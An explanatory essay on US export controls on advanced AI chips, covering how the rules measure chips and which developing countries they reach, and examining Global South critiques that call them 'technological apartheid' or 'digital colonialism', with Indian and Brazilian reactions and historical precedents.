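# Global South critiques of AI chip export controls as technological apartheid or digital colonialism

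## What do US chip controls restrict, and which developing countries do they reach?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted foreign sales of the chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under these export controls, sellers need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to sell or transfer listed products abroad. American officials say their main aim is to keep advanced computing power from China's armed forces and the companies that might supply them. But chips pass through many intermediaries before reaching a user, and BIS has extended the rules from China to dozens of other countries, many of them poor.

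These extensions have drawn objections from the Global South, a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, whose interests often differ. Some critics call the controls "technological apartheid", meaning that powerful states sort other countries, without their consent, into ranks with unequal access to technology. Others call them "digital colonialism", arguing that foreign owners of digital infrastructure extract value from poorer countries and keep them dependent.

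Whether either charge is fair depends partly on what the rules restrict. BIS published a three-tier ranking of the world's countries in January 2025, abandoned it in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but many critiques describe it as if it were still law. The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and reaches fewer developing countries.

### Chips, training and inference

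An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and producing a single answer means multiplying them by other numbers billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. The chips at issue, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), contain thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work in parallel, with fast memory close by. Operators connect hundreds or thousands of GPUs in a data centre to work as one machine. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. Its H100, on sale since 2022, is no longer the fastest, but people usually measure compute, the processing power used for AI, in H100s.

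To train a model, chips run it on an enormous body of text or images, measure the error in each prediction, and adjust every parameter to make the next error slightly smaller. They repeat this for weeks or months. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) takes many thousands of chips, closely connected so that they can keep exchanging these adjustments.

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. The parameters no longer change, each request is a separate and fairly small job, and a modest model can run on a single chip. A popular service still needs many chips because it answers many people at once.

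An H100 can both train AI models and run them, and an export official can't tell from the chip which use the buyer intends. BIS therefore regulates by the chip's speed, the quantity, the destination and the customer. It has never written a rule that requires a license for training but not for inference, and the stated purpose of the rule now in force, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers both training and running advanced models.

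### How BIS measures a chip

The regulatory yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 performs about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length thus puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale.

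In October 2023, BIS adopted total processing performance (TPP) as its measure and set the main threshold for a single chip at 4,800. It added a further test for smaller chips that have high performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, so "advanced" chips include hardware that is now six years old.

TPP doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has nearly the same TPP as the H100, but its larger and faster memory makes it noticeably better at inference with big models. TPP can conveniently be added across chips, so BIS can set an allowance for a buyer or a country in the same unit as the threshold for a chip. A thousand H100s, for example, come to 15.8 million TPP. The conversions into H100s below divide TPP by 15,800. They somewhat overstate how many chips an allowance covers, because newer chips use it up faster. A B200, which Nvidia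 announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000, so an allowance equal to a thousand H100s covers only about 440 B200s.

### Why Washington can control a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. A chip shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in Brazil may never enter the United States. US export controls still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods made abroad as American.

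The rule covers a chip only if it meets certain tests. First, the maker must have relied on listed American technology or software, or used a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology. Almost every advanced chip meets this test, because chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machines. Second, the chip must fit the technical description, for which TPP is the main criterion. Until 2025, the chip also had to be bound for a listed country or company. The AI Diffusion Rule, the three-tier rule of January 2025, widened this last test to the whole world.

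*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that in October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that exporters may supply only with permission. From then on, foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) in any country needed a BIS licence to supply these companies with chips the companies had designed themselves.

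Critics who object to the reach of American law need to distinguish jurisdiction from licensing. BIS may set conditions on any chip that falls under US export law, but a shipment to Kenya needs no licence unless a particular provision requires one. The distinction has become more important since November 2026, because BIS repealed the tiers that rationed chips by country but, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. BIS therefore still has the jurisdiction it would need to ration chips by country again.

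### From China to other countries, 2022 to 2023

BIS released the first controls, aimed at China, on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original test combined arithmetic speed with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions of its chips for the Chinese market that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly, so they were legal to sell. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange test with TPP, which brought those versions under the controls.

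The same revision extended the controls well beyond China. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to nearly all countries in three groups defined in BIS's export regulations: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). At that time, the groups included developing countries such as Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Mongolia, Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan, as well as the rich Gulf monarchies. Many Global South countries were therefore subject to licence requirements more than a year before the tier system became public.

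BIS also began to consider who owned the buyer. A company headquartered in a D:5 country or in Macau (a Chinese territory that the rules list separately) needed a licence wherever in the world it took delivery, and so did its foreign subsidiaries. When BIS later stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters apparently thought this requirement had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance of 31 May 2026 that corrected them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), on the same guidance, lists Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of where such a subsidiary might be located. The ownership test therefore affects developing countries that host Chinese investment, even where their own companies can buy freely.

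### The AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which for the first time set export terms for every country. The bureau warned that advanced models could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also said the models could widen access to healthcare, education and food if "validated entities" ran them under secure conditions. Much of the rule described how to obtain that validation.

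The three tiers, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) summarises them, were these:

- Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, were exempt.
- About 120 countries could import chips up to a national cap.
- Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could import none.

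None of the eighteen exempt allies was in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia, which explains much of how the controls were received. But wealth alone did not determine which countries were exempt and which were capped. Switzerland, Israel, Poland and Singapore were capped along with India, Brazil and Nigeria. The barred group followed the arms-embargo list, so it included some of the world's poorest states, such as Haiti and South Sudan.

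The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the cap at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country from 2025 to 2027. Discussions of the rule usually give the cap as 790 million TPP, which assumes 15,800 TPP per GPU. A government could double its cap to 100,000 GPUs by signing an arrangement with the United States that aligned its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with US policy.

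A capped country could have hosted far more than 50,000 GPUs. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the cap counted chips that arrived under ordinary licences from 1 January 2025, but not those owned by validated end users, companies whose security BIS had vetted in advance. If the rule created ranks, they were at least as visible in its two grades of validation as in the cap. The universal grade was open only to companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country. Companies from anywhere else, except Macau and the arms-embargoed states, could apply for the national grade, which came with a separate allocation for each host country. Both grades required companies to meet American standards for cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. An American cloud provider could in principle have built data centres in Nairobi and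 Jakarta on one authorisation, while a Kenyan or Indonesian rival would have had to seek approval country by country.

Small purchases had their own exemption. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a buyer anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) in a calendar year without a licence, and these purchases fell outside the national cap. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a conglomerate could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). The US Census Bureau's *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to people who file export declarations, described these quantities as well below what training the most advanced models requires. It also listed sales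 through distributors as excluded, which may have been an obstacle in countries where Nvidia and the big server makers sell mainly through local dealers.

None of this took effect in practice, and the country caps never stopped a shipment. Shortly before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements and promised a formal rescission and a replacement. Both took eighteen months. Meanwhile, the tiers, the cap and the low-volume exception stayed in the published regulations, and even specialist lawyers were unsure which parts still applied. A critic who looked up the law in 2026 could easily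 have mistaken the tiers for live policy.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, ended the bureau's presumption that it would refuse licences to ship the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. The bureau began to judge applications case by case instead. US controls have generally tightened since 2022, but this revision eased them even for China, the country the policy targets.

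### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding even though the public may comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted the rule, and that it was meant to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, spoke only of China and did not mention the five countries to which the rule newly extends licence requirements.

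BIS wanted to close the remote-access gap. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could rent time on them in, say, Malaysia, send its data over the internet and receive a trained model. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the controls did not cover this, because BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. BIS now makes some claims about the legality of earlier deals of this kind that Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider contestable, so the status of existing data centres may well end up in court.

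Under the new provision, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will supply more than 12 million TPP of compute (about 760 H100s) to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The threshold counts only compute supplied to those companies, so a data centre of any size may serve other customers. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has tried to prevent evasion by counting sites that share work over a network as one and by extending the duty to later owners and operators. A data centre that imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese firm must therefore obtain a licence at that point. Centres that already had such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks out videos or products for users,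 because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

The second provision is the one that has angered governments in the Global South. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS justifies this by a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there could end up with buyers whom the controls are meant to exclude. It does not accuse these countries of dangerous projects of their own. For Brazil, at least, the grounds are thin. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule gives no reason for grouping Brazil with four South-East Asian hubs. The journalist suspects, plausibly, that the reason is a large data centre planned at the port of Pecém by TikTok, the video service that the Chinese company ByteDance created.

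The five-country requirement does not apply to a buyer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files the required reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring H200s into São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company that wants the same chips in the same city has to apply. BIS may exempt American companies because it can investigate and punish them much more easily than foreign ones. Still, this exemption comes closer than anything else in current law to what critics mean by digital colonialism, yet, oddly, much of the argument has been about the defunct caps.

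The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting other senior officials. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, with penalties that could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. Developing countries that are free of licensing today therefore have some reason to enforce US controls in their own data centres.

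The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to show that their processors are not controlled AI chips. Foundries must presume that an advanced processor is one unless it is shown otherwise in a recognised way, and BIS has now removed several of those ways for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. By BIS's description, these designers should include young firms in Malaysia or Brazil, which have no part in the trade in Nvidia hardware.

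Finally, BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule: the worldwide licence requirement behind the tiers, several of its exceptions, and a control on exporting the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had correctly predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to influence officials under Trump. The new administration dropped the ranking of countries but is still concerned about third countries, and it now addresses that concern through a short list and a question about the customer.

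### Who needs a licence today

No country now has a numerical cap on the chips it may import. The position for developing countries at the beginning of December 2026 is this:

| Destination | Licence for advanced chips? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries (group D:5) and Macau | Yes | China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan |
| Most other countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Egypt, Jordan, Mongolia, Pakistan |
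| The five countries named in November 2026 | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand |
| Other developing countries | No, for most buyers | Argentina, Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, South Africa |

The arms-embargo group has more than 20 members, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Membership of the groups can change. For example, BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 early in the year, after the State Department lifted the country's arms-embargo status. Singapore is rich but is grouped with the developing countries at the United Nations.

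Most of Africa and Latin America, and much of South Asia, fall in the last row of the table. A Kenyan company that wants 10,000 H100s for Kenyan customers needs money, electricity and a willing seller, but not a US licence. It would need a licence if its parent company were Chinese, or if it planned to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer.

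## What do "technological apartheid" and "digital colonialism" mean?

Both expressions are older than the chip controls. People use "technological apartheid" to complain about being excluded from technology, and "digital colonialism" to complain about the terms on which they are included. A country can have both grievances at once, as India did over a single computer in the 1980s.

### India and "nuclear apartheid"

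Indians speak of "technology denial" when supplier countries refuse to sell them equipment with possible military uses. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami 2026) traces the experience to 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian reactor that ran with American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control such exports. In 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) placed similar controls on rocket technology, and India's space agency had to reinvent components that foreign firms already sold.

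The best-known protest came from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, after the country's nuclear tests of May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had legitimised the arsenals of five states, and that its indefinite extension in 1995 had made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. Most other countries were protected by an ally's nuclear weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia lacked this protection, and Singh called the result "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". India wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

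The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* had applied the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to American sanctions on Pakistan months before Singh used it. Not all South Asians accepted it. A critic of the tests in the regional magazine Himal Southasian listed the fight against "nuclear apartheid" among the high-minded arguments of "the bomb's apologists", and thought it had nothing to do with India's real reasons.

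Singh's demand could be met by treating all countries equally or by moving India into the privileged group, and the second happened. The United States agreed to civilian nuclear trade with India in 2008, and India joined the MTCR in 2016. The Indian magazine Swarajya called its membership the end of "systematic apartheid against India", which it said had come only once India could build what others had denied it. The regime stayed the same for countries still outside it, just as apartheid continued in South Africa when its government treated Japanese visitors as "honorary whites".

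### The Cray supercomputer

In the mid-1980s the Indian government wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to the December 1986 Christian Science Monitor article *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, by which time most of the forecast period had passed. But a supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, would get hold of the technology. They wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty.

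India had asked to buy a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 supercomputer. In October 1987, the two governments settled on the single-processor X-MP/14, which the United States allowed India to buy for $20 million. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* called India the first Third World nation to receive such clearance. A month later, a minister told the upper house of parliament that the Americans considered the larger model "not releasable" but that the smaller one met India's needs. The minister's written answer, recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), did not describe the refusal as unjust.

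The machine also came with strict conditions of use. ThePrint describes high fences, guards with rifles and a computer room that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter. According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*, the machine remained under direct American security until 1994. So India had reason to complain of being excluded from the better model and subordinated in its use of the lesser one.

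American suspicions had some basis, though. A March 1993 *Washington Post* story by Stuart Auerbach, reposted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites an Indian press report that guards turned away engineers who tried to use the weather computer for work on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray offered this as proof that its safeguards worked, but it also showed that there was real demand for military computing.

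Auerbach wrote mainly about a second sale, of a $10 million machine that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then Indian engineers had built a supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Its latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and it had 14 buyers, among them universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. A Cray executive complained that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington think tank, thought the outcome vindicated the policy. He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

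Critics of the chip controls now cite this history. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* opens with the Cray negotiations and then turns to GPUs. *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, a piece by Indian analysts in India's World, draws on the country's experience of being denied technology to recommend more international partnerships, not self-sufficiency. The parallel is limited because Param's designers could buy their processors off the shelf, and a country under chip controls can't buy the ones it most wants that way.

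### Who says "technological apartheid" about chips?

The phrase "technological apartheid" also has roots in writing about poverty. The sociologist Manuel Castells used it in *End of Millennium* (1998) to describe Africa's lack of telephones, computers and reliable electricity, which export controls had not caused. Development agencies used a similar expression, "cyber apartheid". In *Digital Capitalism and Development*, Nederveen Pieterse (2010) was sceptical of the programmes that went with it and thought their main purpose was to open new markets.

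Very few people seem to have applied the exact phrase "technological apartheid" to AI chips, but close variants are easier to find. One is *Silicon Borders*. Another is "partition", which Khalid (2026) uses in *Open source ecosystems defeat Washington's attempts at technological partition*, a striking choice of word for a column in the *Mail & Guardian*, a South African newspaper. Khalid thinks the partition is failing because developers are adopting open-source models regardless. Some supporters of controls themselves draw the nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

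"Technological apartheid" is therefore better understood as a name for an argument than as a slogan with a large following. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. One state sorts the others into groups, and the group decides which chips a buyer may have.
2. A buyer's group depends on where it is located or where its parent company has its headquarters. The buyer need not have done anything wrong, and the countries concerned had no say in the sorting.
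3. Advanced chips matter so much that exclusion will keep a country poor or weak.
4. It is unjust to hold people in an inferior position because of a status they did not choose.

The first premise described the AI Diffusion Rule well but fits current law less well, since most developing countries now need no licence for most purchases. The second is strongest for the five countries named in November 2026, where American-owned buyers are exempt but local ones are not. It is weaker where a country is in a group because of something its government has done, or where it can leave the group, as Cambodia left the arms-embargo group this year. The third is an economic claim, and the size of the compute divide and the uses of the chips both bear on it.

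### From dependency theory to digital colonialism

The other charge comes from dependency theory, a mainly Latin American school of economics. Around 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, working for the United Nations, described a world economy with an industrial centre and a periphery that sold raw materials. He argued that the prices of raw materials tended to fall relative to those of manufactured goods, so the periphery had to export more and more to pay for the same machine. In the 1960s Andre Gunder Frank went further, arguing that trade with the centre had produced the periphery's poverty. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto thought that dependent countries could still industrialise, but that foreign capital would shape how they did it. In all these versions, the poor country already belongs to the world market but is disadvantaged by its position there.

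Michael Kwet applied this thinking to computing in *Digital Colonialism* (2019), with South Africa as the main case. Kwet argued that American companies control the digital world at the levels of software, hardware and network connections, and use that control to collect rent, gather data and shape what people can do with their machines. Kwet's proposed remedy was technology that its users own and can alter, such as free software and decentralised networks, rather than better access to Silicon Valley's products.

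In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias used "data colonialism" for something broader. They argued that companies now appropriate human life as a source of data, much as earlier colonisers appropriated land and labour. In their view, this also happens to people in rich countries, and China is a centre of it alongside the United States, so their theory is only partly about relations between North and South.

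*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, brought the tradition into AI research. They looked for colonial patterns in discriminatory algorithms, poorly paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems on vulnerable populations, and the dominance of a few rich countries in the debate over AI governance. Their examples did not include an embargo on chips, and the first American controls of this kind came two years later.

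Later authors have moved the idea towards infrastructure:

- *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) still defines digital colonialism mainly through data. Large technology companies extract it without consent or fair payment, keep the infrastructure in their home countries and leave local competitors little room.
- *LLM Harms* (2025) adds compute, with training data flowing north and southern countries renting processing power back at premium prices.
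- *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is about regulation. It describes compute-based controls as "enforced technological underdevelopment" that pushes countries towards software and computing services from the North.
- *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), which reports on a workshop about the semiconductor industry, names export restrictions and high capital costs together as what locks the Global South out. It cites *Decolonial AI* in describing the result as a colonial dynamic.

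The charge of digital colonialism begins from the fact that people in poorer countries rely on chips, data centres and models that foreign companies own. Critics argue that these companies set the terms and take out more in rent and data than they leave behind in skills and local capital. This also stops local competitors from growing, which keeps the country dependent. They conclude that the arrangement is unjust even if every customer signed the contract willingly. The argument does not require a shortage of chips, but it relies mainly on the claim that owners take out more than they leave behind, an empirical claim that could be true of one country and false of another.

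### Why the remedies can conflict

If BIS dropped its licence requirement for Brazil and an American cloud company filled São Paulo with new GPUs, hospitals and start-ups could rent as much compute as they could afford. That would answer most of the charge of technological apartheid, but it would do nothing about digital colonialism and might make it worse, since Brazilian firms would build their products on a foreign company's machines and find it costly to leave.

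Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) makes this objection most fully. It argues that in earlier decades a developing country could use foreign technology to build expertise and start its own firms, as China did, whereas American companies now offer "leased access to AI platforms". The essay responds to the Trump administration's plan to export complete packages of American chips, data storage and models. Supporters of the plan present it as the generous alternative to Biden's controls.

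American arguments for exports sometimes support the critics' case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank that wants the government to do more to spread American AI in the Global South, expects these technologies to give "vast soft and hard power" to the countries that develop and spread them. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the Diffusion Rule, sees an advantage in the norms of a recipient society "evolv[ing] alongside their technology". Access can also depend on loyalty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

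The conflict also runs in the other direction. *Resistance Technologies* (2025) argues that most of the Global South cannot compete with American firms in hardware and software, and should not make that its strategy. It favors technology built around the needs and values of local communities. Someone who sees the controls as apartheid could fairly call this accepting exclusion. By contrast, participants in the workshop behind *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* imagined an ideal future in which governments ensure "(unlimited) access to technology". That responds to the charge of exclusion, even though the paper diagnoses the problem as colonial. However, the paper also calls for redistributing knowledge.

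Local ownership might satisfy both sides. Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, a feature in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, describes the issue as whether the Global South will own AI or "merely rent it". A Brazilian company that could buy H100s freely and run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) on them would own much more of its AI than a customer of an American cloud. But the chips would still come from Nvidia. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) relays a warning that packages sold as "sovereign AI" can conceal dependence on the United States, and *Great Power Antinomies* argues that open-weight models don't change the basic relationship. Critics who object to this dependence are asking for an independent chip industry, and China is the only developing country close to having one.

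A critic can consistently make both charges against the November 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned buyers, because it puts local owners at a disadvantage and steers local customers to foreign suppliers. A week before BIS filed the rule, Revista Opera's *A geopolítica da IA e o projeto de dominação dos EUA* (2026) called for public AI infrastructure to break the "digital colonisation" of Brazil by the United States. Under the rule, that project would need American permission if it used American chips.

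### How well do the analogies fit?

From 1950, South African law assigned every person a race, which determined where they could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry. It also denied the black majority a vote in their own country. Chip controls classify states and companies. An Indonesian engineer loses no civil right under them and can use the same chatbots as an American. Race does not explain the groupings either, since the Diffusion Rule ranked Japan above Switzerland. The controls most resemble apartheid in how they treat companies, because a firm with a Chinese parent keeps the same status wherever it takes delivery.

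Using "apartheid" to mean only exclusion leaves out part of its history. The mines and farms could not run without black South Africans, so apartheid brought them into the economy as cheap labour and kept them from advancing. This is closer to what critics of AI mean by "colonialism".

Colonialism is the looser word. Critics usually object that nobody has conquered anything, but its users have had an answer since at least 1965, when Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, described neo-colonialism as the condition of a state that is formally independent while outsiders direct its economy. A stronger objection is that much of the literature is not about chips. The abstract of *Artificial intelligence colonialism* discusses labour exploitation and environmental damage and does not mention export controls. Vayez (2026), in *AI Is Recreating a Colonial World Order*, mentions them only briefly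 before turning to content moderators in Kenya and the small share of venture capital that African start-ups receive. These arguments show that chip controls are colonial only if the restrictions also push countries to rely on foreign providers, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues.

Colonial history offers a closer precedent for chip export controls than data extraction does. Britain's Iron Act of 1750 encouraged its American colonies to export raw iron but forbade them to build new mills and furnaces for finishing it. A rule that lets a country rent compute but requires it to get permission to own the equipment is somewhat similar, though the American motive is security and the British one was profit.

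Sceptics say that such words exaggerate a dispute about trade licences, belittle the victims of the original systems and distract from the security problem. Wisconsin Project's *Made in America* argued after the 1998 nuclear tests that American exports had fed the arms race in South Asia, and calling the controls apartheid does not answer that argument. The word "colony" is certainly being used too loosely. *Great Power Antinomies* notes with some scorn that Europeans now warn that their own continent is becoming a "digital colony".

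Defenders reply that the terms describe a pattern nobody would notice by reading one rule at a time. Each denial had its own justification, whether plutonium, rockets, the Soviet Union or China. Yet Singh's 1998 map left Africa and southern Asia outside, and the 2025 list of exempt allies again included no country from either region. This seems to me the best defence of the terms, but it supports a weaker description than apartheid. India was once outside the missile regime and is now a member, and most Indian buyers of AI chips now need no licence. Goswami compares technology denial to a club whose members share a benefit and keep outsiders from it. Clubs admit outsiders who have something to offer, and India had engineers, a large market and strategic weight. Most of the countries still outside have much less to bargain with.

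## Which governments and writers have objected, and to what?

Jaswant Singh was advising a prime minister when he denounced "nuclear apartheid". Ministers in the countries named in the November 2026 rule have been much more guarded about chips. They have asked for clarification, offered inspections and told their data centres to comply. Economists, columnists and think-tank fellows, who do not speak for governments, have used harsher language.

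### India and the tiers of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule put India among the capped countries. Raj Shekhar criticised it in an article for ORF America, the Washington affiliate of an Indian think tank. Shekhar works on responsible AI for India's software industry association, so the article is an expert's opinion from an industry the cap would have affected, not a statement of Indian policy.

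Shekhar did not object to controls on China and considered the measures of October 2022 to December 2024 understandable. Shekhar also accepted extending them to countries that helped China or Russia evade them, as long as Washington identified those countries from evidence and not speculation. In Shekhar's view, the January rule did not meet that condition and reflected "an excess of fear and unchecked paranoia". By Shekhar's count, it restricted about 150 countries, which some commentators justified by saying that such countries had weaker ties to the United States or stronger ones to its adversaries. The rule restricted India even though it belongs to the Quad, a security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia.

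Shekhar overstated the case in writing that Washington was restricting nearly three-quarters of the world's population from critical American AI infrastructure. For most of these countries, the rule set a cap rather than a ban. The objection to being ranked without evidence is much stronger.

Shekhar proposed that the United States help countries such as India and Brazil with infrastructure. In return, it could ask for cooperation on AI safety, data for American researchers, duty-free entry for American AI products or lower tariffs on other exports. The article quotes a press suggestion that India use its "continental size datasets" to negotiate better access to GPUs. Anyone who accepts Kwet's account of digital colonialism would object to such a deal, since the country would give up data and become dependent on foreign hardware. Shekhar complained that Washington had misjudged India, and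 a higher place in the ranking would have resolved most of that complaint.

The Indian government also bargained. In February 2025, a month after BIS published the tiers, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump issued a joint statement in which they promised to cooperate on access to computing power and processors and announced a road map for building American AI infrastructure in India. They accepted that the technology needed protections and controls, and did not protest against the caps. Washington dropped the caps three months later, but American chip companies and European governments had complained about them, so it is hard to know how much India's diplomacy contributed.

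### Brazil

Brazil's first official response was cautious. On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA* (2026) reported that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government was assessing the rule's effect. Relations between the Brazilian and US governments were already bad. A week later, Galão's *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (2026) described how chips and trade had revived the dispute between Lula and Trump after three weeks of relative calm.

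The most detailed Brazilian analysis is by a journalist, Queiroz (2026), whose article *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* appeared on the technology news site Capital Digital. Queiroz pointed out that the rule is not an embargo, since Washington may approve or refuse a sale. But BIS had not named any Brazilian company involved in diversion or offered evidence of any case in Brazil, so Queiroz called the country's inclusion preventive.

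Brazil thus has the best claim under Shekhar's test of evidence over speculation. The Brazilian Report speculates that Washington is worried about TikTok's planned data centre at Pecém. That would explain the listing but hardly justify it, because other provisions already cover Chinese companies that buy chips or rent large amounts of computing power abroad. Requiring a licence from every Brazilian-owned buyer as well makes sense only if BIS fears that Brazilian buyers will smuggle chips or act as fronts, and it has published nothing to suggest that they do.

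Queiroz's second objection was that American-owned buyers are exempt from licensing and need only send BIS monthly reports on the equipment, its capacity and its recipients. A Brazilian company could qualify for Redata, a Brazilian programme that lowers the cost of building data centres, and then have to wait for Washington while an American competitor in the same city went ahead. Queiroz thought this would add a condition Brazil does not control, but would not make Brazilian investment unviable. Operators must also establish who owns and ultimately controls their customers, and whether a customer is building a model for a restricted company. Brazilian data centres must therefore screen their clients by American criteria, which is awkward for a government that wants a "sovereign cloud".

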